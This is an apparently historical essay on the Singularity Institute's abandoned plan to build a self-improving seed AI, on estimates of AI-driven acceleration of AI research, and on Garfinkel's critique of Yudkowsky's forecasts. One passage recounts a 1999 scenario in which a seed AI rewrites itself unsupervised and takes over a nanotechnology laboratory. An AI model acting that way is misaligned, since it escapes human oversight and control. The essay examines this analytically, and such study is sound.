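Small teams produced some of the important ideas. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards, and the result persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks. Eight people, most of them at Google, wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer in 2017. These are the best examples for Goertzel's side, because a few people with the right idea overtook much larger groups. But the Toronto network learned from more than a million labelled photographs that other researchers had collected, and the Transformer became a general-purpose system only after companies trained much larger versions on much more text.

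*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power companies use to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even fourfold growth multiplies computing power about a million times in ten years. Final training runs are also only part of the expense. In 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a public model. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

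In 2000 the Institute budgeted $300,000 for two developers over three years. Anthropic's experiment on supervision used about $18,000 of computing, more than half of the $30,000 that Yudkowsky had thought would be enough to start work. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that companies produced over 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025 and that they no longer disclose the training code or the amount of data behind several of the largest. So a small team could not easily copy their methods even if it could afford the computers.

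An economist writing for Econlib agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. One reason for the economist's doubt was that people learn about the world better by observation than by imagination, which may also help explain why experiments take so much of the budget. A seed AI in a basement would have had plenty of time to think about its next design but very little hardware to test it on.

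All this shows that one route to general ability was expensive, but it cannot rule out a cheaper one that nobody has found. Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar possibility when they ask why researchers have mostly discovered methods that work well at large scale. One answer is that companies had ever larger computers and looked for methods that would use them. If everyone had still been using 2001 hardware, more people might have looked for the compact design that Goertzel wanted. But Goertzel and Yudkowsky did look for it on the hardware of the time, and neither produced a general AI.

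### AI that works on AI

Yudkowsky dropped his January 2000 plan within the year, but one part of it now looks rather good, the proposal to reach a seed AI through commercial tools for programmers. Anthropic released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, and its staff use it to develop the next models.

Claude has no hand-built "codic cortex", though. Anthropic measures its contribution in several ways, all of them with weaknesses that the company mostly admits:

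| Measure | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | From low single digits in early 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026 | Counts lines, whatever their importance |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Quantity, not quality, so "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain |
| Research staff's estimate of their output with Claude's help | Four times as much, the median of 130 people in March 2026 | People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them |
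| Speeding up a small training program | From about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how slow the starting program was |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher did | From 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026 | Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone off course |

On the last measure, Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judges, which in both tests were other copies of Claude, preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time. The figures support the company's claim that Claude is much better at carrying out an experiment than at choosing one. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training program four times faster, so Claude is already far ahead of people at this kind of task.

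In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader index, based on a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work measured was fully autonomous. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, one Claude model investigated how staff did each of them, and a second rated the AI's share. The trend is probably real, because a consistent bias in the ratings would not explain a rise from less than 1 per cent to 26, but the exact share depends on a Claude model's rating of Claude's work.

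Knowing that AI leads a quarter of the tasks is not enough to work out how much faster the whole project goes. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That is well below the fourfold gain its staff had estimated in March. One reason is that people are still the slow part of the work. If AI did nine-tenths of a job instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the job would go only ten times faster. Anthropic has found that its engineers now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

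OpenAI published a more dramatic figure in July 2026, saying that the share of its research computing devoted to AI agents writing code internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, and OpenAI did not disclose where it ended up. The figure shows that the company thinks the agents are worth paying for, but it does not measure how much they have sped up the research.

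Cunningham, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and his colleagues tried to work out from such figures whether the process can sustain itself. They mean something specific by this. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if it would keep getting faster even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of hardware. Whether it does depends on three quantities multiplied together:

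1. How much more efficient the methods of training AI become for each 1 per cent of extra research effort. This has been about 1 per cent, since both have roughly tripled each year.
2. How much more capable the AI becomes when the methods improve. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.
3. How much research effort each point on the index adds.

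Nobody has properly measured the third quantity. Given the first two, it has to be at least 15 per cent for each gain to produce another as large, because 0.065 points at 15 per cent each give almost exactly 1 per cent more research. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If the staff's fourfold estimate is right, and AI gave them little help at the beginning, each point added about 9 per cent.

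At 9 per cent, a 1 per cent improvement leads to a further 0.6 per cent, then to about 0.35 per cent, and the effect dies away. Progress would continue as long as companies kept adding people and computers, but it would slow if they stopped. If the true gain was only a doubling, each point added about 4 per cent.

These are rough estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues think the third quantity is increasing. An average over 16 points could hide a much higher value for the last few, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They think it is more likely in narrow abilities that are easy to check, such as making programs run faster, than in the broad abilities that matter to most of the economy. Yudkowsky had foreseen something similar in his plan, where a self-optimising compiler was supposed to become very fast without becoming creative.

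I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues show why it might not, even if AI could do all the research. Ideas may become harder to find, as they have in other industries, or the methods may need more computing power than anyone has.

They give an extreme case in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, the quality of the methods and the computing power itself. With computing power fixed at 10, raising the quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Real methods are unlikely to hit such a hard limit, but a milder limit would have kept a brilliant program on the Institute's own machines well short of its potential. In the 2000 plan, the AI would have overcome the shortage of computing power by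 inventing nanotechnology and building more hardware.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers the delay before a more capable AI makes research more productive. Yudkowsky's seed AI would have rewritten itself and immediately continued as the new version. A company today usually has to train, test and deploy a new model, which takes months. So even if the feedback became strong enough to sustain itself, the AI's capabilities might take years to rise, roughly as Goertzel predicted in 2001, unless the AI also found a much faster way to build its successor.

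## Did beliefs about dates change, or beliefs about difficulty?

People who discuss the future of AI often reduce a person's outlook to a date, called a "timeline". Someone with a short timeline expects AI beyond the human level soon. This makes the Institute's reversal look easy to explain: Yudkowsky expected such an AI by about 2010, it came to seem further off, and he stopped trying to build it. But his dates rested on several beliefs, which could change separately:

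1. When the world would get an AI beyond the human level, whoever built it.
2. When the Institute could build one.
3. How hard it is to build intelligence.
4. How hard the goal problem is, meaning the problem of giving a self-improving AI the right goals and keeping them intact as it changes.

In September 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he thought other AI researchers would need until 2020 to "think their way out of a cardboard box", and that he wanted to finish his own AI by 2005. Both dates were for the same machine, so the fifteen years between them reflect how much faster he thought he could work than everyone else.

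The difficulty of a task does not by itself determine its date, because a hard task can be finished early if enough people work on it. In the 2000 plan, Yudkowsky quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky did not know how much of this was still needed, but hoped that 0.3 Manhattan Projects and one Drexler, meaning himself, would be enough. He thought a couple of dozen people could probably reach the Singularity if they had unlimited time, though perhaps not by 2010.

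The goal problem hardly figured in Yudkowsky's thinking at that point. In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) described how he hoped events would go, and nobody in his account checks the AI's goals. The Institute would get the use of the world's spare computing power for a day, and the seed AI would start running on 8 January 2008. At nine in the morning, Eastern time, it would begin rewriting itself, and only the people in one room would know. It would take over the Institute's nanotechnology laboratory at ten, and the Singularity would follow at two in the afternoon.

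### Where the dates came from

Yudkowsky's first predicted date depended on hardware. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, the 1996 version of "Staring into the Singularity" arrived at 2021 by extending the trend in computer speed and adding a simple model of computers that improve themselves. In a simple model of this kind, computer speed doubles after every two years of research, and AIs running on those computers take over the research. They need two years for the first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, for a total that never exceeds four years. The model assumes that the AIs already exist and leaves out how anyone would write them.

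By January 2001 Yudkowsky was giving 2008 as his date for the Singularity. Jim Fehlinger, another Extropian subscriber, remembered that he had previously said 2035 and 2025. Yudkowsky replied that the date had changed mainly because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. Before that, he had imagined the whole human race pooling its machines. He added that nanotechnology and, to a lesser extent, cognitive science and commercial AI had moved much faster than he expected. He had also stopped asking how absurd it was to think he would ever draw a state pension, which called for a date by which the Singularity would surely have happened, and started asking how soon he had to do anything he wanted to do before it. That new question called for an earlier date.

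His other reason was a lower estimate of the computing power needed. A brain cell fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take only a few steps in a row in the time it takes to recognise a face. It compensates by doing an enormous amount at once. Yudkowsky thought much of this work was naturally a sequence of steps, which a fast processor could carry out with far less total computing power. He cut his estimate by three or four orders of magnitude. The next day he gave the old figure as 10¹⁷ operations a second, which he had associated with 2025, so the new one was between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴.

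That cut alone could have moved the date, although he did not do the calculation. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, and a factor of 10,000 is about thirteen. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, as people often assumed at the time, these take 15 to 20 years, which would move a date of 2025 to between 2005 and 2010. A change in his view of the brain could therefore have caused most of the change in his date, even if he had learned nothing about how to build a mind.

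In January 2002 Yudkowsky gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. After that, he and the Institute rarely gave dates. When a subscriber to the SL4 list asked in May 2006 what to do about irresponsible predictions, Yudkowsky answered that he could not repair popular futurism and had "larger fish to fry". The list by AI Impacts has nothing from him after 1996. Its next entry from anyone at the Institute is from 2013, when Muehlhauser argued for uncertainty because surveys of experts are unreliable, better hardware is not enough without software, and software may advance in jumps.

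### The 2017 bet

A date reappeared in January 2017, when Caplan (2017), an economist who thought Yudkowsky's fears fanciful, announced a bet between them on whether AI that humans did not control would end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. If any biological humans were still living on the Earth's surface on that date, Yudkowsky would pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

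These terms are weak evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought the end of the world was. A commenter, the economist Scott Sumner, asked how the bet differed from any other loan. If a bank lent Yudkowsky $100 at 2 per cent above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and, as with the bet, he would not have to repay it if everyone was dead. The loan would be the better deal however likely he thought the disaster was.

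Yudkowsky commented that his bet with Caplan was not necessarily "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one of them that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky joked about using Caplan's luck to save the world. He conceded that when he imagined what to ask for, survival until 2030 "seemed like the most I could reasonably ask", which suggests he found an earlier disaster easy to imagine. The AlphaGo bet is probably better evidence, since it shows that at least one part of AI had advanced faster than he expected.

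### Statements about difficulty

In these years Yudkowsky said more about difficulty than about dates. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, who wanted governments to regulate AI, criticised the Institute's account of Friendliness as too vague. Yudkowsky admitted that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete. He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information the AI receives, and computations it knows how to perform. He found it "alarming" that he did not have the full specification.

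He also told Hibbard that people who did not understand intelligence might be able to "brute-force" it with enormous computing power, but that nobody could produce Friendliness that way. On this view, faster computers could bring a powerful AI closer while leaving the problem of its goals as hard as before.

A year later the Institute still thought it could build an AI. In its bulletin, Emerson described a nearly finished design that had grown out of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, and he claimed "strong progress" on the formal theory of Friendliness that the project was waiting for.

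Yudkowsky then withdrew his support for the earlier design on his own website. He wrote that he no longer considered the theory in *Levels* useful for building an AI from scratch, though he still thought it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. The entry must date from 2006 or before, because in it he expected the book containing *Levels* to appear in late 2006. He also wrote on the site that he considers everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", and described his research programme as a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself precisely, including the part that does the modifying.

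*A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, opens with the reporter recalling that, when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill him at 99.5 per cent. The table compares the main statements, with a blank wherever the speaker did not address a belief.

| Date and source | When the world gets it | When the Institute builds it | How hard intelligence is | How hard the goal problem is |
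|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, Yudkowsky, from AI Impacts | 2021 | | | |
| September 1999, Yudkowsky | 2020 | 2005, as a wish | | |
| October 1999, Yudkowsky | | 2008, as a hope | | |
| January 2000, Yudkowsky | 2020 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Too complex for any one project | A precaution for later stages |
| January 2001, Yudkowsky | 2020 at the latest | 2008 | He has worked out how to do it | |
| June 2001, Yudkowsky | | | | Central to the design |
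| January 2002, Yudkowsky | Probably 2008–2015 | | | |
| May 2003, Yudkowsky | | | Huge computing power might be enough | "Very hard" |
| May 2004, Emerson | | | Design "close to completion" | "A great deal of work remains" |
| About 2006, Yudkowsky | "Very shortly", on a historical scale | | 2002 theory no use for building AI | Needs a formal theory |
| February 2011, interview by Karnofsky | | No date | | Groundwork unfinished |
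| 2013, Muehlhauser, from AI Impacts | Uncertain | | Software may advance in jumps | |
| January 2017, bet with Caplan | Possibly before 2030, half in jest | | | |
| 2020, Soares | | | | Main research "largely failed" |
| 2024, MIRI | | Nobody should build it yet | | Solution unlikely in time |
| September 2025, The New York Times | | | | 99.5 per cent chance of death |

### Three explanations

If the Institute stopped trying to build AI because it came to think AI was further off, its expected dates should have moved later before it stopped. It should also have resumed building when those dates moved closer again.

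If the goal problem came to look harder, the Institute's predicted dates could have stayed the same. The Institute would have become more cautious as it learned more about the problem, and its biggest retreats would have come after failed attempts to solve it.

If people stopped expecting a superintelligence to be good by default, that change should have come early, before anyone had an opinion on how hard it was to give an AI the right goals. Until then, they would have expected the AI to find the right goals for itself, so its builders would have had no such problem to solve.

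Later expected dates are the weakest explanation for why the plan was given up. In June 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI* made the AI's goals central to the design, the Institute still expected to succeed in about 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky decided to stop in 2002. That January, his likeliest dates had slipped by a few years at most and were six to thirteen years away. The date in the 2017 bet was thirteen years away. The expected wait was roughly the same, so it cannot explain why the Institute was preparing to write its own AI in early 2002, while in 2017 MIRI was doing private research on how somebody might build one safely.

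It is harder to tell what they believed after 2013 because they gave so few dates. Muehlhauser's uncertainty, the lost AlphaGo bet and the remark about 2030 suggest that Yudkowsky and his colleagues came to take an early arrival more seriously. If they had given up the plan because they thought AI was far off, they should then have gone back to building it. MIRI hired programmers again in 2017, but not to build a seed AI, and by 2024 it was asking governments to stop everyone from building advanced AI.

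The 2006 statement shows that building intelligence had come to look harder to Yudkowsky, since he had lost confidence in the only design he had published in detail. But Emerson was still praising that design's successor in 2004, when the Institute had already adopted its policy of waiting. Yudkowsky's loss of confidence may explain why the Institute did not resume building, but it came too late to explain why the Institute stopped.

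The expected arrival date of nanotechnology may also have mattered. Yudkowsky had wanted to finish by 2010 because he feared a nanotechnological war, and in January 2001 he thought the technology was speeding up. Emerson's bulletin of 2004 does not mention nanotechnology. It justifies working on AI by comparing it with devices that connect brains to computers, and says that AI was likely to come first and was easier for a small organisation to advance. If the fear of war had faded by then, waiting would have seemed less dangerous. That would help to explain the Institute's patience, but Yudkowsky did not give it as a reason.

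The early record fits well with the explanation that Yudkowsky lost his faith that a superintelligence would be good. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled that even after he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he believed the Singularity was "invulnerable". He thought it would happen if people survived long enough, and that it would be too clever to go wrong. When he began to take Friendly AI seriously, he still did not feel that failure was possible. This explains how he could write a long document about the danger and then launch Flare five weeks later.

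By 2008 he held the opposite view. Under Caplan's announcement, a commenter called entirelyuseless wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 that year, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody created a superintelligent AI without the right goals and the world survived. Leaving interest aside, the trade made sense for Yudkowsky only if he put the chance of having to pay at 1 per cent or less. That low estimate may have partly reflected doubt that anyone would build such an AI while both men were alive to settle the bet.

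But a person can stop expecting superintelligence to be good by default and still try to build a good one, as the Institute did for years. Its later moves fit better with a growing belief that the goal problem was hard. Yudkowsky called the problem very hard in 2003, and in 2004 the Institute made solving it a condition of starting to build. MIRI's leaders judged their main research a failure in 2020, and by 2024 they doubted that anyone would solve the problem in time. Yudkowsky took on the goal problem because he no longer expected superintelligence to be good by default, and the difficulty of that problem then drove the Institute away from building.

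### Why shorter dates could discourage building

Whether a problem can be solved "in time" depends on dates as well as difficulty. Let W be the number of years until somebody else builds a superintelligence, B the number the Institute needs to build one, and G the number it needs to solve the goal problem. The Institute did not use these symbols. In the plan of 2000, W was 20, B was 10, and G was negligible, so the Institute had ten years to spare and starting soon made sense.

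Once the goal problem matters, both B and G have to be smaller than W, even if the two kinds of work go on side by side. If G is 30 and W is 20, the Institute fails however quickly it can write the AI. If W falls to 13, it fails by a wider margin. It can still try to reduce G by doing theory or increase W by persuading everyone else to wait. MIRI tried theory until about 2020 and then turned to persuasion.

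So shorter dates can push an organisation away from building if it thinks the goal problem will take longer than the time left, but they don't have to. Shane Legg, who criticised Yudkowsky in 2008, also thought that G was larger than W, and AI Impacts records that a year later he expected human-level AI in 2028. But Legg thought a partial solution was worth having, while Yudkowsky thought it would be fatal. That disagreement affected what each of them did more than any difference over dates.

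### Lack of money, staff and progress

A less flattering explanation is that the Institute stopped because it could not do the work, and found the theoretical reasons afterwards. In January 2001, when a subscriber asked Yudkowsky "Where is the beef?", he answered that he had said he thought he knew how to build the AI, not that he had written the method down, raised the money or hired anyone. The Institute still needed tax-exempt status, a design detailed enough for engineers, funding, and finally the engineers. It got its tax status three months later, but it never got as far as hiring the engineers. It became the kind of "shoestring operation" he had warned against in the plan of 2000, one that relies on willpower to make up for inadequate resources.

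The order of events in 2002 fits this explanation. The Institute may have shelved Flare by that summer, and Yudkowsky dated his change of mind to late 2002 in one account and somewhat earlier in another. The Institute, which had no working software, little money and one official researcher, then adopted a policy under which it did not need software yet. When Karnofsky asked in 2011 why it had so few impressive achievements, the staff answered that it had changed direction a lot and that Yudkowsky had decided Flare was the wrong problem. They were also wary of developing patents or commercial products, because knowledge useful for building general AI could be dangerous. These reasons may have been sincere, but they also excused a lack of results.

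The Institute's actions once it had money are evidence on the other side. In 2011 it was spending about $500,000 a year, more than the $300,000 it had once budgeted for three years. It had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the previous year, and it told Karnofsky that it had no immediate plans for more funding. *SIAI Fundraising*, an analysis of its tax forms, shows that its spending grew with its income, with part of the increase going to the Singularity Summit and a programme for visiting fellows. As its income rose, building an AI became a smaller part of its stated purpose.

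Supporters of the resource explanation can reply that the expected cost had also risen. The staff told Karnofsky that a project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year, once they had the groundwork and the right team. In *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, a November 2011 online discussion, someone familiar with the Institute's plans wrote that it still had no core research team for Friendly AI but could gather a competent one with abundant funding. So a lack of money still held the Institute back, but the money was needed for researchers to work on the theory.

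The Institute's treatment of practical experiments is further evidence that it did not give up the plan simply for lack of means. In the discussion *SIAI’s Short-Term Research Program*, a former visiting fellow recalled being told that the Institute dropped such experiments when Goertzel left, and that the people in charge considered them too unsafe. If this secondhand account is accurate, safety was one reason the Institute stopped work it had already been paying for.

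Two comparisons suggest that neither a lack of resources nor fear of the danger is always enough to make people stop building AI. Goertzel's colleagues lost their company, their salaries and most of their staff in 2001, and went straight back to writing code. Legg took the danger seriously but still co-founded DeepMind and built powerful AI. The Institute lacked resources and also strongly feared getting the goals wrong, so we cannot tell from its history which would have been enough to stop it.

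MIRI's later summaries do not help much. In December 2025 MIRI said its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research on building such AIs without catastrophe. This leaves out the early years, when Yudkowsky was trying to build the AI quickly and barely discussed its goals. In January 2024 MIRI had dated the turn to the goal problem to about 2003. Letters or board minutes from 2002 would be better evidence. If they showed that the Institute turned away a willing programmer or donor because the theory was not ready, they would support Yudkowsky's account. If they showed instead that the founders had run out of money for engineers before anyone proposed to wait, the decision to wait would look more like a way of making the best of failure.

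## Do the failed early plans discredit the later warnings?

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and that people should work to improve the slim odds of survival anyway. Ben Garfinkel, an AI risk researcher, noticed that the essay alarmed many readers although it contained little new argument, and he concluded that they were relying on Yudkowsky's reputation. That June he published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* to argue that they were relying on it too much. Some of his main evidence came from the Institute's first years, when Yudkowsky also expected a new technology to destroy humanity.

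### Garfinkel's six examples

1. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010, and extinction to follow unless superintelligence came first.
2. In 2001 he thought his own small team could finish an AI beyond the human level in about 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel included Flare and the design papers here, because he knew of nothing significant that anyone had built on them.
3. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected one team to make a sudden leap with little computing power.
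4. By the early 2010s he was treating his arguments for AI risk as nearly conclusive, although Garfinkel thought they had large gaps. Yudkowsky later recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent in those years.
5. In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which use the theory of rational choice to predict how an advanced AI will behave. Garfinkel thought later critics had shown that the theory predicts very little about this.
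6. As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

On the third example, Garfinkel objected to Yudkowsky's reasons as much as to his forecast. Yudkowsky had described a team that goes into a basement with some new insights and comes back with an AI able to reprogram itself. One of his reasons was that a person's genome is less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind cannot be very long. Garfinkel accepted that about ten million lines of code might be enough to match a person. But a short program may still need enormous computing power, so its length does not show whether insight or hardware is the bottleneck.

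Garfinkel concluded only that readers should give Yudkowsky's probability of an AI catastrophe no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He still thought that misaligned AI might deserve more attention than any other threat to human survival, and he put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He mostly left aside the arguments for AI risk, which he had discussed two years earlier in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He told readers that he had cherry-picked the examples, that a full survey would leave a better impression, and that there was about an even chance he would want to correct something.

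### Youth, disavowal and candour

Yudkowsky was about twenty when he last revised the nanotechnology forecast, and one reader compared bringing it up to digging out an old school essay. At school, this reader had believed that the American economy would collapse and that any given nuclear power station was quite likely to explode within a year. Critics could hold Yudkowsky's early opinions against him only because he had written them down.

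Garfinkel rejected the comparison, arguing that few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, drew the opposite lesson. He thought better of a young person who acts on strange views than of one who holds equally strange views with equal confidence and doesn't act on them. That is a fair point about character, but it has little bearing on whether the forecast was good.

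Yudkowsky has also disowned his early work. He once asked readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky, and another statement on his website sets the cutoff at the end of 2002. One of Garfinkel's defenders replied that disavowing a bad prediction does not remove it from the record. That is true, but a forecaster deserves more trust if they would no longer make the same prediction on the same evidence.

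But the disavowal does not cover everything Garfinkel criticised. He quoted the Institute's page for would-be programmers, which he dated to 2005 or earlier. On it, Yudkowsky wrote that a successor to the theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* might let the project "get by with fewer people", provided they were brilliant. By then Yudkowsky no longer believed that a superintelligence would be good by default, but he still thought a very small team could build one. The debate with Hanson came after that.

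Yudkowsky's defenders also pointed out that he had published his own mistakes. *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky 2008) began a series of posts about his younger selves in September 2008. As a boy, he had dismissed as denial what adults told him, that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he called his view of morality the "more embarrassing error" of those years. He also publicly concluded that his first design would have killed everyone, which few founders do. The change of mind went against his interests, since he had asked donors to pay for the AI he now declined to build, although the Institute had little means of building it anyway.

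It is less clear that Yudkowsky found the error by himself. One commenter traced the objection to the Extropian mailing list, where Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, told Yudkowsky on 6 December 1998 that an AI could be highly intelligent without having any motive to act morally. Yudkowsky took more than three years to agree.

Garfinkel gave Karnofsky credit for this sort of change. Karnofsky had publicly dismissed much of the case for AI risk, came to take it seriously, and then wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. Garfinkel saw that as a reason to trust his future judgement more, and by the same standard Yudkowsky's posts should earn him some credit too. But Garfinkel had a narrower complaint. The posts explain why Yudkowsky was slow to worry about an AI's goals, but Garfinkel had looked for one in which Yudkowsky asked what the failed nanotechnology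 forecast should teach him about forecasting AI, and had not found it. *My Best and Worst Mistake* comes closer, because it deals with Yudkowsky's method. In the 1990s Yudkowsky had deliberately refused to define intelligence, having seen researchers choose a narrow definition, write a simple program that met it and announce that they had built an intelligence.

### How far one wrong forecast should move trust

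A simple calculation helps here, though all the numbers in it are invented for illustration. Suppose there are two kinds of forecaster. A good one's confident predictions come true 80 per cent of the time, and a poor one's 40 per cent of the time. A reader starts out thinking it equally likely that Yudkowsky is either kind, and then learns that one of his confident predictions was wrong. Bayes' theorem then gives:

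P(good | wrong) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

The reader's trust in the forecaster halves. But if she has no evidence besides his word, the probability she gives his next confident prediction falls only from 60 to 50 per cent, because even a poor forecaster is often right.

The old forecast counts less against him because he was young when he made it. If there is an even chance that his judgement has changed so much since 1999 that the forecast is no evidence about him now, her trust falls only to about 38 per cent.

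How Garfinkel chose his examples matters more. The calculation assumes that the reader checked one prediction without knowing how it had turned out, but Garfinkel went looking for failures. One commenter compared this to hiring an investigator to list every bad thing done by Alice, who is widely considered very moral. If the list is shorter than people expected, they should think better of her. If a forecaster has made ten independent confident predictions, the chance that at least one failed is about 89 per cent for the good kind and almost 100 per cent for the poor kind. Learning only that a failure exists should therefore lower the reader's trust from 50 per cent to about 47.

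Garfinkel had first meant to answer this by claiming that a dramatic and overconfident belief guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. A career has few such beliefs, and if Yudkowsky had three and two of them failed, the reader's trust would drop to about 18 per cent. Garfinkel gave up the claim because he was not sure that these were the guiding beliefs, and in reflections added under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* he conceded that his central thesis was "importantly under-supported". The two oldest examples also come from the same few years and the same picture of a race between technologies, so they are closer to one failure than to two.

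The dates in the failed early plans are weaker evidence against the later warnings than they look. For AI, 2010 began as a deadline, and the Institute described its 2001 estimate as only a guess. Defenders also cite the dates in Yudkowsky's favour. In 1999 he wrote that the most realistic estimate was 2020 for a seed AI surpassing the human level, and before 2015 for nanowar. One commenter, who expected an AI like that in the 2020s, argued that the 2020 estimate was far better than the near-zero chance almost everybody else would have given such an AI at the time. The nanowar estimate was wrong, since no such war had happened by 2015.

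Garfinkel has a stronger case about Yudkowsky's confidence in his designs. Even the MIRI employee, who defended Yudkowsky on most points, called the early belief that the Institute's first untested idea would work "very dumb". Flare adds little to that case. Gwern, a writer who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, thought Flare's premise ludicrous at the time, but he noted that hardly any effort went into it and that critics had since made far more of it.

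Another reader wondered whether the nanotechnology forecast could count against Yudkowsky at all, since nobody would have been alive to give him credit if he had been right. Another commenter replied with a counterexample. In it, you are tied up in a room with a friend called Eli, who is 99 per cent sure that a device in the corner is a bomb with an even chance of going off in any given minute. If you start out as confident as he is and ten minutes pass without an explosion, your confidence should fall to about 9 per cent, because a real bomb would go that long without exploding only once in 1,024 cases. After twelve hours you should hardly believe him. The reader accepted that survival can be evidence against a prediction of doom. The nanotechnology forecast is an easier case, because Yudkowsky also predicted that the technology itself would exist by 2010, and it plainly did not.

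### Which mistakes carry over

An old mistake counts most against a new claim when both have the same cause. The early belief that a superintelligence would be good by default does not share a cause with the later warnings, which begin by rejecting it. Yudkowsky started out far too hopeful about AI, which is even some evidence that he was not simply an alarmist. But his early hopes do fit Garfinkel's own description of the problem, a "bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions", because predicting that a machine would rescue humanity by 2010 is about as dramatic as predicting that one will destroy it.

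Yudkowsky's early confidence in reasoning without experiment does carry over to his later warnings. In 1999 he was certain that a war would be fought with weapons whose development he could not describe, and in 2000 he designed a mind that nobody had built. By 2022 he was nearly certain what a machine that did not yet exist would do. Such reasoning can show that a danger is real, but each step that nobody can test should lower the final probability further below 100 per cent.

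Readers found a similar pattern in Yudkowsky's writing on physics, where he had argued that the "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics is plainly correct. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought he was mostly right but overconfident. Christiano objected to his comparing many-worlds to the Earth going round the Sun, which people can confirm by observing the solar system even if much of their physics is wrong. If Yudkowsky makes the same kind of error about AI, the danger could be large without being nearly certain.

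His expectation of a sudden jump partly carries over to the later warnings. Garfinkel argued that it was a central premise of the classic case for AI risk, and pointed to MIRI titles such as *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. One critic replied that the danger is much the same whether an AI takes a week or four years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that almost nobody in the field expected it to take twenty years. The same critic had cited Christiano as saying that Hanson came out of the debate badly. Christiano corrected him, saying that he had criticised Hanson's dates but thought the world had turned out more like Hanson's predictions in how gradually AI improved and how widely the progress was spread. A jump lasting years would still be dangerous, but it would give people some warnings to act on, which makes near-certainty of disaster harder to justify.

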